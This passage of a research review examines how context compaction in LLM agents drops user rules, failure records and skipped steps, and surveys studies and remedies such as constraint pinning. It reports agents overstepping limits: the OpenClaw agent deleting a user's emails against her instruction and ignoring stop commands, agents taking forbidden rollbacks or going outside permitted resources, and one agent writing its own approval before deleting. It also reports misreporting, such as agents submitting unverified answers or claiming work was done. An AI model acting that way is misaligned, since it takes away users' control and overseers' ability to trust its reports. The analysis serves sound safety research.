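All of these comparisons rest on few runs. Salle and colleagues used three papers, two programs and six training tasks, and ran each configuration twice per task, so each PaperBench score comes from about six runs. A cheap model graded the PaperBench code without running it, and the averages leave out runs that produced no valid submission. A drop of 20 points shows up in such data, but a drop of five might not, so a score that barely changed doesn't rule out a small effect.

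### Why the results differ

CompAct-Bench appears to show that compaction ruins more than 40% of tasks, while the other two studies find that it usually does little harm. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agent could do in each study after losing information.

CompAct-Bench limits the number of actions, so each one an agent uses to recover lost information leaves one fewer for finishing the task. The agent tried to recover something in 95% of the failed continuations where this was relevant, and it repeated finished work in 55%. The agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments had hours to recover information and repeat work. In Belcak and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about the same number of bugs at the tightest setting as with its full history, but wrote 5.3 million tokens instead of 3.1 million. Some of the extra text was summaries,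 but some may have been repeated work that CompAct-Bench's limit would have cut short. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote no more than it did with its full history.

The fixed 10% summary length also matters, but its effect is less straightforward. The coding histories in CompAct-Bench averaged only 2,300 tokens at the earliest cut, so their summaries could be only about 230 tokens long. Cim and colleagues' models wrote nearly 1,000 tokens when they summarised a history of about that length. For the late search histories, which averaged 29,300 tokens, the 10% rule allows roughly twice as much as those models wrote. The limit is therefore tightest for short coding histories and loose for long search histories, yet coding results were much better. Where the progress is stored seems to matter more than how long the summary is.

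This also helps to explain why Salle and colleagues' agents coped so well. All three benchmarks have a fixed goal, and the agent's work accumulates on disk, where the agent can reread it. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". They also compared compaction thresholds only with each other, never with a version without compaction, so a loss that was the same at every threshold would not appear in their results. At the highest threshold, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged less than one compaction per run, which is close to having no compaction.

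CompAct-Bench and Belcak and colleagues always gave the agent its original instructions again after compaction, whereas Salle and colleagues left only the summary. This should have made Salle and colleagues' tasks harder, but their agents kept their scores, presumably because the summaries and files made the goal clear enough. The summaries often lost the rules that came with the goal, though.

### Summaries written for the next step

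Belcak and colleagues first treated compaction as ordinary summarisation and found that it worked poorly, because models tended to give all facts equal weight and to overemphasise whatever the history repeated. The best summaries contained a copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, the conditions for considering the task complete, and pointers to anything else the remaining work required. Belcak and colleagues call these summaries "carefully cherry-picked briefs for further execution" and contrast them with narratives of what happened.

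A work report, however, is mostly a narrative of what happened, and a summary that fits the remaining work more closely may contain less of that narrative. A brief for the payment agent would list the leftover calls to the old interface because the agent still has to deal with them. It wouldn't need to mention that version 4.2 broke login unless the agent seemed likely to try that version again.

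Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need the history. Their example is an agent that tosses a coin many times and must later give the result of one particular toss. A fixed-length summary will eventually lose some results, however good the summariser is. They propose keeping a searchable log of every message so the agent can look up the toss it needs. A user who asks why the agent chose version 4.1, or whether it ran the integration tests, is asking the same sort of question.

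## Rules about how to work, and what must not be touched

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Within three minutes she asked it what it was doing and told it three times to stop, while it kept running commands to clear the inbox. In the end she ran to the computer it was working on. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation.

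The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, after weeks of good results on a test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* makes the weaker claim that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Her posts don't include the summary that would confirm this. She also acknowledged a possible second cause. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after new messages told it to stop, unless the scaffold held those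 messages back until the agent had finished.

If Yue was right, the agent lost both its reason to wait and its ability to tell that it had broken a rule. An agent can't see that it has deviated from an instruction it no longer has. It could give Yue an accurate list of every email it deleted without mentioning the violation. Yue noticed because she remembered the rule herself.

### The inbox experiment

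*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned Yue's account into an experiment. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, totaling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The scaffold compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using a prompt from OpenClaw known as Pi. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going." or something similar, and never approved a deletion. The scaffold did not block deletions.

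They made 20 summaries this way and continued from each of them five times, with a different wording of "keep going" each time:

| Stage | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next user message | 13 of 100 |

The Pi prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the rule survived in only five of the 20 summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that continued from a summary without the rule (37%), and in two of the 25 that continued from a summary with it (8%). In one session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary also changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

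The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The experiment also lacks a control in which the agent reads the rest of the inbox with its full history. The agent was well through the emails by the time of the compaction, and deleting them may have become a more natural next step. However, the sessions with the restated rule started from the same summaries and the same mailbox, and restating the rule prevented more than half of the sessions with deletions. The rule's absence therefore probably explains a good part of the 30.

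### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then measured how often summaries keep rules of this kind, which they call side constraints. A side constraint governs how the agent does a task and keeps applying to later steps, but removing it doesn't change the goal. They wrote 15 side constraints, including "draft messages but let me send them", "never include my name", "always search the web before answering" and "use metric units".

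For each test they added one constraint to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the history. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the result still contained the rule. A human who labelled 50 cases without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with all of them. The table gives survival rates in per cent:

| Method | Agent using tools | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
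| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes single tokens) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

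The paper's headline figure, that compaction keeps 17% of such constraints, is the plain average of these 24 numbers, which vary widely. The open models that write summaries average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, though on fewer trials and with histories of 220,000 tokens. Even the best combination, GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt, kept nearly every rule in web research but almost none in chat. The way the chat histories were made partly explains the low chat results. Wang and colleagues built each of the 100,000-token chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first message had little to do with most of what followed.

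Rules survived more often when the user stated them later. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt on the tool-using histories, 36% of rules in the first user message survived, compared with 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. Rules also survived more often in shorter histories, at a rate of about 90% at 10,000 tokens. As in Cim and colleagues' tests, summaries grew far less than the histories did, so the summary of a short history had room for a larger share of its contents.

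Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of the rule gave a smaller gain, raising survival from 24% to 38% in the same setup. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. On the chat histories, this raised survival from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most constraints were still lost.

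### Why real coding sessions look better

Salle and colleagues found that a much higher share of constraints survived in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. They sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, and judged that 81% of them survived in the next summary. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked about 75% as preserved.

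The losses depended on the kind of constraint. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as working in a certain order or pausing for review, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a file alone. The payment owner's rule about the billing folder is a scope exclusion. Because the sample had only 39 process instructions, the true loss rate for that group could be from about 23% to 52%. The second judge found a higher loss rate for process instructions than for scope exclusions, but both remained well above the average.

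Losing a rule does more harm than losing a feature requirement, because the agent can't recover the rule from its files. Summarisers also drop rules more often. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because a summariser writes down what it needs to continue. An agent has to know the features to continue, but it can keep working, incorrectly, without the rules.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from what each study counts. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues' definition mostly excludes. Process instructions and scope exclusions fit that definition better, and about 64% of them survived.

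The choice of summarising model could explain much of the remaining difference. Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules in ProgramBench, where the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit derived work. All the agents had the same scaffold and prompt, which asks for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules on average, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of this spread arises because the GPT models compacted more often, and losses grow over repeated compactions. Still, the spread is as wide as the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues' 17% comes largely from small open models and two methods that write no summary, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code.

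Two differences in study design would tend to make Wang and colleagues count more rules as lost than Salle and colleagues. Wang and colleagues stated each rule once, in the first message, which is the worst place for it, while SWE-chat users could state theirs at any point before the compaction. Wang and colleagues' judge had to find the rule as a stated instruction, whereas Salle and colleagues' judge also accepted a summary that clearly implied it.

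Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the long coding histories of agents that worked on those issues. The open summarisers kept only 21% to 29% of the constraints. These were natural rules in coherent histories, so the model probably explains more of the gap than the artificial rules and stitched histories do. Running one set of rules through both setups would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

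### What agents do once a rule is gone

A missing rule matters only if the agent would have behaved differently with it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this with nine short scenarios and seven models. Each scenario starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some harmless work, the user makes a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

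No model broke the rule when it was visible in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Without any rule, they took the same action in 47% of runs, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect but not all. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of runs.

The 30% reflects both how often summaries lose the rule and what agents do without it. Chen separates the two by editing the summary by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given the full 5,900-token history, so length wasn't the cause.

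Chen also had each of three models continue from the others' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record was due to its summaries, not to special caution as an agent. The agent appears to matter as well, though, and Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the agent doesn't. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93% for DeepSeek itself, which is a large difference even with only 15 runs behind each figure.

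Models can still follow some rules after a summary drops them, because they learned those rules in training. Chen compares five arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or writing emails only in English, with four norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the trained norms. Models often refuse to leak personal data even without being told to, but they don't learn in training to leave a particular shop's billing folder alone. Compaction therefore puts users at the most risk when their rules are local and arbitrary. A safety test limited to requests for obviously dangerous actions would miss most of this effect.

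In Chen's scenarios, the user asks outright for the forbidden action. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies situations like Yue's, where nobody asks for it. The agents carry out ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. Each task has a permitted way to finish, but late in the task the agent also has a tool that its instructions forbid it to use. In one task, the agent must prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release without carrying it out. It must wait for the release owner if a check fails, and the check always fails.

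On four such tasks and with five models, the agents never took the forbidden action when they had the full history or a summary that included the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, they took it in 87% of runs. Ying and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of those summaries, so this rate measures what happens after a rule is lost, not how often summaries lose one. They also picked four tasks with high violation rates from a set of ten. Across all ten, the rate was 62%.

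Their shortened summaries also change the goal. In the rollback task, the instruction to prepare a plan became "recover the production API". An agent that reads this no longer sees the ban on acting, and its goal now calls for action. The inbox summary that turned suggesting into deleting made the same change. The verb in a task often sets a limit, so a summary that changes the verb can lose the limit even if it lists the rules separately.

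The agents in these runs mostly described their actions accurately. In the ten-task study, they took a forbidden action in 62% of runs, but their status reports disagreed with the true state of the environment in only 4.4%. In the examples that Ying and colleagues print, the status messages stay confident and give no sign that a constraint is missing. One agent wrote that it was moving straight to a rollback because a direct one was "warranted". A reader who didn't know the original instruction would have found nothing wrong with that message.

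The harm is harder to detect outside controlled tests. Salle and colleagues checked what agents did after the compactions in SWE-chat. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Among those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 constraints (19%) that the summary had kept. In ProgramBench, agents broke dropped rules about twice as often as kept ones, but broke either kind in fewer than 1% of cases. Both differences could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping a rule caused the violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, most of the runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction. The rates in the controlled tests are high because every run leads the agent to a point where the rule matters.

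### Why restating a rule works in some tests and not in others

Putting the rule back stopped every violation in Chen's scenarios and in Ying and colleagues' four tasks. But in the inbox experiment, 13 of 100 sessions still had a deletion after the rule was put back. SWE-chat agents violated about a fifth of the constraints that their summaries had kept and that came up again.

The number of chances to go wrong is one likely reason. A scenario in Chen's benchmark ends with a single decision, whereas the inbox agent could delete an email at any step of a long session, and one deletion counted as a failure. Suppose an agent obeys the rule 99.7% of the time at each decision. Over 50 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

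> 1 − 0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

which is about what Wang and colleagues observed. The 99.7% isn't arbitrary either. It is how often the same model complied in another of their tests, when the rule came right after the summary and the agent had a single request to answer.

In that test, the model complied only 73% of the time when it had the full history and the rule was about 100,000 tokens back. It complied more often when the history was compacted and the rule was added at the end. So a model can become much less likely to follow a rule as the rule gets further back, even while it is still in the context window. In the inbox experiment, the user restated the rule only once, and the session could then grow by tens of thousands of tokens.

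The rule may also conflict with the summary. For example, the summary might describe the job as deleting spam, while the user's next message contains an instruction not to act yet. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, a conflicting statement did far more damage than length. Some of the 13 failures look like attempts to follow both the rule and the summary. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step.

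Agents sometimes break a rule they can see because following it would keep them from reaching the goal. In Ying and colleagues' first study, on six tasks, agents took a forbidden action in 28 of the 300 runs in which the action was available and the rules were intact. The published counts add up only if all 28 came from one task. In that task, the agent must recover a missing research artifact using only its own lab's resources, and report that it is blocked if it can't. Two of the five models each went outside the lab in all ten of their runs, and a third did so in eight. Keeping the rule in the context can't fix this. It does leave the agent able to report the breach, though neither study tests whether it would.

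### Copying rules past the summariser

The obvious remedy is to keep rules away from the summariser, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The scaffold stores each rule separately, puts it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. In the notation used earlier, this moves the rule from H to P. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens per compaction. It still worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones.

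Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was only in the history.

Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in a system message that the scaffold never compressed. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, and by 45 when it came from the agent's memory. But a user who thinks of a rule halfway through the work, as the payment owner did, normally types it into the conversation.

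The scaffold must therefore find the rules before it can pin them. Chen's scenarios avoid much of this problem because each has a separate turn that sets out the policy. Wang and colleagues test this search for rules directly. In their setup, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads every user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the scaffold attaches to each summary. The model rewrites each constraint as one sentence and stores a short quotation as evidence. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading a whole history took at most 13 seconds.

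These figures are encouraging, but the test made the constraints easy to identify. By default, Wang and colleagues introduced each one with the words "For the rest of this session", which marks it as the kind of instruction the extracting model is prompted to keep. Under that prompt, the model keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and discards any that belongs only to the current task.

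Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" could easily fail that question because it was about one inbox check, and so could "leave the billing folder alone", which concerns one upgrade. Both matter for hours of work and through many compactions, but neither would obviously apply to an unrelated question. A looser test would catch them, along with many remarks that aren't rules. The reported capture rate doesn't measure how many irrelevant remarks end up on the list, so a cluttered list would score just as well.

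Rules written by real users are also harder to recognise than the 15 test constraints. In one of the GitHub issues, a user asks to "just ignore the runtime errors about being unable to send the tracing information". This tells the agent what to leave alone, but it doesn't explicitly forbid anything and could pass for background information. Chen accepts that pinning can't handle constraints that nobody states in quotable form.

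Rules also expire. Yue's rule was meant to last until she gave permission. If a scaffold kept restoring it afterwards, the agent would hesitate over work she had approved and might report a violation that never happened. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it, but their procedure only covers adding constraints to the list.

A scaffold could avoid most of these judgements by keeping every user message verbatim, as Semenov and Dorofeev's method does. The agent would then see the rule in its original wording, followed by any later permission. Keeping these messages takes little space when the agent writes most of the history. Wang and colleagues' tool-using histories contain an average of nine user messages and their research histories contain one, but their chat histories contain 257. Chen's results offer some indirect support, because the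 only compaction method that always kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, produced no violations. But keeping user messages doesn't preserve a rule that the agent read in a project file or a company policy document, so the agent would have to reread it.

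## Failed attempts and skipped steps

Keeping every user message would preserve the payment owner's rule about the billing folder, but not the broken login or the missing integration tests, because the owner never wrote about either. A summariser can copy the command and error from the failed installation of version 4.2, since both are in the transcript. The skipped tests left at most a remark in the agent's reasoning, so a summariser may have to notice that they are missing.

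### What a useful record of a failure contains

Once an agent reverts a failed attempt, the workspace often looks as if the attempt never happened, unless the agent committed it to version control before undoing it. The summary may then be the only account the agent will read. To be useful, it needs to record what the agent tried, how it failed and what the failure rules out. These are three ways of recording the same failure:

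| Entry in the summary | What was tried | How it failed | What that rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Had trouble with the upgrade" | Only roughly | No | No |
| "Version 4.2 broke login, so went back to 4.1" | Yes | Yes | Only by implication |
| "Version 4.2 broke login. Stay on 4.1 unless the login code changes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that reads only "had trouble with the upgrade" may install 4.2 again because it is the newest version, or it may give up on version 4 altogether. The most complete entry guards against both mistakes. The condition in that entry also matters, because a failure seldom rules something out forever. If the owner rewrites the login code, 4.2 is worth another try.

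The CompAct-Bench search task with the eight-author article illustrates the last column. When one summary ruled out the article and pointed to a different trial, the agent finished in four actions. Chen and colleagues found that the agent needed 22 to 36 actions, or used up all 39, when the summary left the article open. But clearly ruling out the article didn't always shorten the search. After two other summaries that did so, the agent took 28 and 36 actions.

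Some scaffolds keep a separate, structured record of failures. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a memory shared by groups of search agents. For each failure, it stores the type, a signature for recognising it, advice on what to do instead, the number of repeats and the time of the latest one. Each repeat strengthens the advice not to retry. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a method called folding, which turns each earlier attempt into a short diagnostic digest and lets the agent choose which attempts to reread in full, which ordinary compaction doesn't allow.

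### Repeated work after compaction

Chen and colleagues examined the failed continuations in CompAct-Bench to see which summary errors went with which behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol first checked the summaries against its lists of what the agent needed. It then coded the agent's later behaviour without seeing the summary or the errors it had marked. This separation matters because an annotator who knew that the agent had repeated a step might look harder for a matching gap in the summary.

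Three of their six error labels concern finished work and settled questions:

| Error in the summary | Meaning | Share of failures that ran out of actions (%) | Difference in repeated work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact, piece of evidence or identifier is missing | 48.8 | +18.2 |
| Lost resolution | Something the history settled or rejected is missing or open again | 3.6 | +14.2 |
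| Progress loss | Finished or pending work, test status or current position is wrong | 44.6 | +13.8 |

The last column compares failures that had the error with failures that didn't. Agents repeated finished work in 54.8% of the failures where this was possible, so the difference listed for critical omission implies a rate of roughly 64% in failures with that error and 46% in failures without it.

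These associations among failures don't establish that an omission caused the repetition, because a history with a lot of finished work gives the summariser more to leave out and the agent more to repeat. The published rates also exclude successful continuations, so they don't show how often an agent succeeded despite the same errors.

Lost resolution is the label closest to a missing failure record, but it is too rare to support firm conclusions. Agents whose summaries had this error reopened settled questions three points less often than the others, although one would expect them to do so more often.

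Compaction can also send an agent into a loop. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required finding answers in files, databases, documents and the web. After every step, the agent rewrote its history as a short working memory containing the goal, finished work, computed values with their evidence, and open items. This changed average accuracy by at most two points in each group of models, but it increased repetition. On one benchmark of business questions, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none without compaction. In one case, GPT-5.5 had its answer by the ninth call and then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

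The loops had different causes in different models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without inspecting the data when they had no compaction. With compaction, 81% of their repeated actions re-checked a result still in memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which tended to give up early, mostly fetched information again after a rewrite had dropped it, and only 14% of their repeated actions re-checked a result still in memory.

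A more complete memory would therefore help the Gemini and GLM agents most directly. Sourati and colleagues attribute the GPT models' re-checking to distrust of their own results. The models may instead have re-checked values because the memory kept the value but not the fact that the agent had already checked it. Sourati and colleagues report that most models kept 92% to 100% of computed values in each rewrite on that benchmark, but give no such figure for completed checks.

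### Whether a recorded failure prevents a repeat

In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested failure records directly with a puzzle in which the player moves screws between holes to release boards. If the player fills the last free hole without releasing a board, the level becomes unwinnable, but the game gives no warning. For each of 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, they restarted the level and let the agent try again. The agent's context contained either nothing from the earlier attempt, the full attempt, or a failure summary that the agent had written.

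None of the 126 retries succeeded, including those in a repeat of the test with three models. In 79% of retries, the agent reached exactly the same dead end as before. This happened at least as often when the agent had the full history as when it had no history.

The summaries suggest a reason. All 24 attributed the failure to a missed click or a missing observation, none stated that the free holes had run out, and 15 included an instruction to resume the failed attempt. They recorded what the agent had tried but gave the wrong cause, so the agent couldn't use them to tell what to avoid on the next attempt.

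Zhang and colleagues conclude that a failure record helps only if it contains a causal lesson that constrains the next plan. Their experiment shows that records without such a lesson didn't help, but they never tested a record that had one. Even a correct lesson might not have been enough in this puzzle. When the researchers told agents that the board was lost, nearly all recovered, but 34 of the 45 that recovered then built another dead end. Planning around a limited number of holes is harder than avoiding a known bad version of a library, so the payment agent might benefit more from a good record.

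But agents sometimes repeat simple failures despite a clear record. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that trained a model for 100 epochs (full passes through the training data) and found that the model overfitted, or fitted the training data too closely to work well on new data. The agent's instruction file included a note that 100 epochs caused overfitting and that the agent should not test this again. The agent still retested it at least six times across several runs, claiming that the context was different this time.

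The note contained all three parts of a useful record, so even a complete note doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. But these incidents don't show how often agents ignored the note or how many re-tests it prevented. The agent's excuse could sometimes be right, since overfitting depends on the model and the data. The note had no condition like "unless the login code changes", which would have given the agent something specific to check before trying again.

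### Why keeping a failure can make it more likely

There is also a case for removing old failures. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely a model was to write a failed tool call before the attempt, and again after the call and its error message had entered the context. The change is the corrective gain:

> G = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the failure)

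Seeing a failed call made all six instruction-tuned models tested more likely to repeat it. The average probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, which suggests that the models were mostly copying text from their context. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

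Deleting the failed attempt altogether led to the most repetition. It multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6 because it restored the context in which the model had made the mistake. The experiment therefore suggests that a record should neither keep the failed call word for word nor omit the failure. A summary entry such as "version 4.2 broke login" resembles the remedy that worked, since it describes the failure without reproducing the command.

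These models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most coding agents, and the copying effect weakened as they got larger. Gumaan also cites work by Yang that suggests a similar effect on real software bugs. According to Yang's model, which was fitted to results from SWE-bench Verified, the error rate of a retry is about seven times the normal rate when the failed attempt is still in the context. Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, but Gumaan objects that this also removes the diagnosis.

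A scaffold can keep the full record of a failed attempt outside the context window and give the model a short description. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a design of this kind, in which one component writes to an append-only record and another derives a shorter store from it for a stated purpose. If the shorter store omits the reason an attempt failed, the scaffold can build a better one from the original record. For example, if an installation broke the login, the agent needs a line about that in its context, but probably not the whole installation log.

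### Skipped steps as a subtraction

A skipped step has no log to keep. It exists only as a difference between what the task required and what the agent did. If R is the set of required steps and D the set of steps done, then

> omissions = R − D

After a compaction, the agent can only subtract the lists that the summary gives it. Suppose the shop's instructions require the agent to install version 4, convert six files and run the integration tests, and it has done everything except the tests. Three different errors in the summary would have these effects:

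| Error in the summary | Steps listed as required | Steps listed as done | Apparent omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Install, convert, test | Install, convert | Test |
| A requirement drops out | Install, convert | Install, convert | None |
| A finished step drops out | Install, convert, test | Install | Convert, test |
| A step is wrongly listed as done | Install, convert, test | Install, convert, test | None |

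If the summary omits the test requirement or wrongly lists the tests as done, an agent that honestly compares the required steps with the completed ones will find no skipped step to report. The agent is unlikely to discover the error from the workspace, because tests that nobody ran leave no trace there. Omitting a finished step from the summary does less harm to the final report, since the agent can still find the converted files, though it may waste time converting them again.

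*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that lost its task during compaction. The user had asked for an analysis of a GitHub issue and no code changes. A scoring method chose which parts of the history to keep, with none protected from removal. It dropped the 9,116-character task and kept a 215-character introduction that the agent had written. The agent then claimed to have read the issue, invented a different problem, spent about twenty steps looking for files that didn't exist, and made an unrelated edit. It had skipped the entire analysis and no longer had the request it needed to notice the omission.

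In another of the paper's examples, the method dropped the record of a fix the agent had just completed and kept an outdated description of the code. The agent reread the file, found code it didn't remember writing and concluded that the issue had "already been fixed". It didn't redo the work, but its account was wrong because the file didn't show who had made the fix. Both examples are selected failures from a version of the method without safeguards, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

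In Li and colleagues' experiments, weaker summaries wrongly listed a step as done when they described a task as complete because the tests passed.

An omission stays visible only if the requirement survives and the summariser doesn't mark the step as done:

> P(omission visible) = P(requirement kept) × P(not marked as done, if the requirement is kept)

"Run the integration tests before you finish" is a process instruction, and summaries in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions lost 35.9% of such instructions. If that rate applied here, at most 64% of skipped steps of this kind would still be visible after one compaction, even if no summary ever wrongly listed a step as done. The sample was small, so this is only a rough guide. A scaffold that always keeps the original prompt would do better if the prompt contained the requirement.

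Comparing the list of planned steps with the list of completed ones doesn't show why the agent skipped a step. Even if both lists were perfect, the payment agent would know that it hadn't run the tests, but not that it lacked the credentials to run them. The owner would probably treat missing credentials differently from an oversight or a decision that the tests weren't worth running.

Partly finished steps cause a similar problem. If the agent has converted four of the six files, "convert the files" belongs on neither list, so a summariser has to split the step to describe it correctly.

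An agent can avoid much of this by recording each skipped step and the reason at the time, for example as "Integration tests not run: no credentials for the test server". The record of the omission then no longer depends on two lists surviving intact. The summariser has an explicit entry to copy, although it can still drop it.

### How often omissions survive

CompAct-Bench comes closest to measuring how often summaries keep skipped or half-finished steps, but it doesn't count them directly. Its progress-loss label covers summaries that omit finished work, omit pending work or wrongly list work as done, so its rates can't separate the errors in the table above. The experiments on rules don't count skipped steps either.

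Chen and colleagues checked whether the agent bypassed unfinished work after compaction or claimed to have completed it. They observed this in 9.8% of the failures where it could apply. It was 3.6 percentage points more common when the summary had lost or misstated progress, a much smaller difference than for repeated work.

The low rate isn't very reassuring, because it covers only failures. An agent that skips a check and still produces the right code counts as a success, and that is when the user most needs the agent to say that it skipped the check. The payment agent could easily be such a case.

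Agents can also skip a step that the summary lists. In one search task, the agent had to work out which of three physical therapists had presented at a conference in 2010. At least three summaries, including Claude Opus 5's, listed searching the conference programme as a remaining step. The agent given Claude Opus 5's summary wrote that the presenter was "likely Youdas or Hollman". It submitted Youdas after using only 70 of its 140 actions, and explained how the clues fitted together. Neither man was on the archived list of presenters that the original agent had found.

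Chen and colleagues argue that the summaries left out the original agent's practice of testing an answer before submitting it. But in the trace they print, the original agent first wrote that it needed independent verification long after the cut, so there may have been no such rule for the summaries to include. The example is better evidence that listing a check doesn't ensure the agent completes it.

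Researchers could test for omissions directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could take histories in which an agent skipped a required step for a known reason, have several models summarise them, and check whether each summary says that the step was required, that the agent skipped it, and why. Asking the agent at the end what it had skipped would then show whether any of this information reached the user.

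## How assumptions and plans become facts in a summary

A summary can mention an assumption or a skipped step and still mislead, if the wording doesn't show that the one was assumed and the other skipped. A transcript shows where each statement came from, because the scaffold stores user messages, tool outputs and the model's own text separately. A summary combines them into one text, where observations, guesses and plans can all appear as plain statements.

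The summary in the payment example left out the assumption about UTC. Suppose another summariser had included it:

| Stage | Text | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | A payment record with the time "14:05" and no time zone | The time zone is unknown |
| Agent's reasoning | "No time zone given. Probably UTC, so I'll convert on that basis" | The agent guessed |
| Agent's edit | Code that treats the times as UTC | The code relies on UTC, for no stated reason |
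| Summary | "Payment timestamps are in UTC" | Apparently an established fact |

Suppose an agent guesses that some timestamps are probably in UTC and edits the code to match. If the summary drops the word "probably", the guess becomes a stated fact. The agent no longer has its original reasoning, and if it checks the code, it finds its own edit, which agrees with the summary. The edit looks like independent confirmation, even though it came from the same guess. The timestamps may well be in UTC, but the agent can no longer warn the owner that nobody checked.

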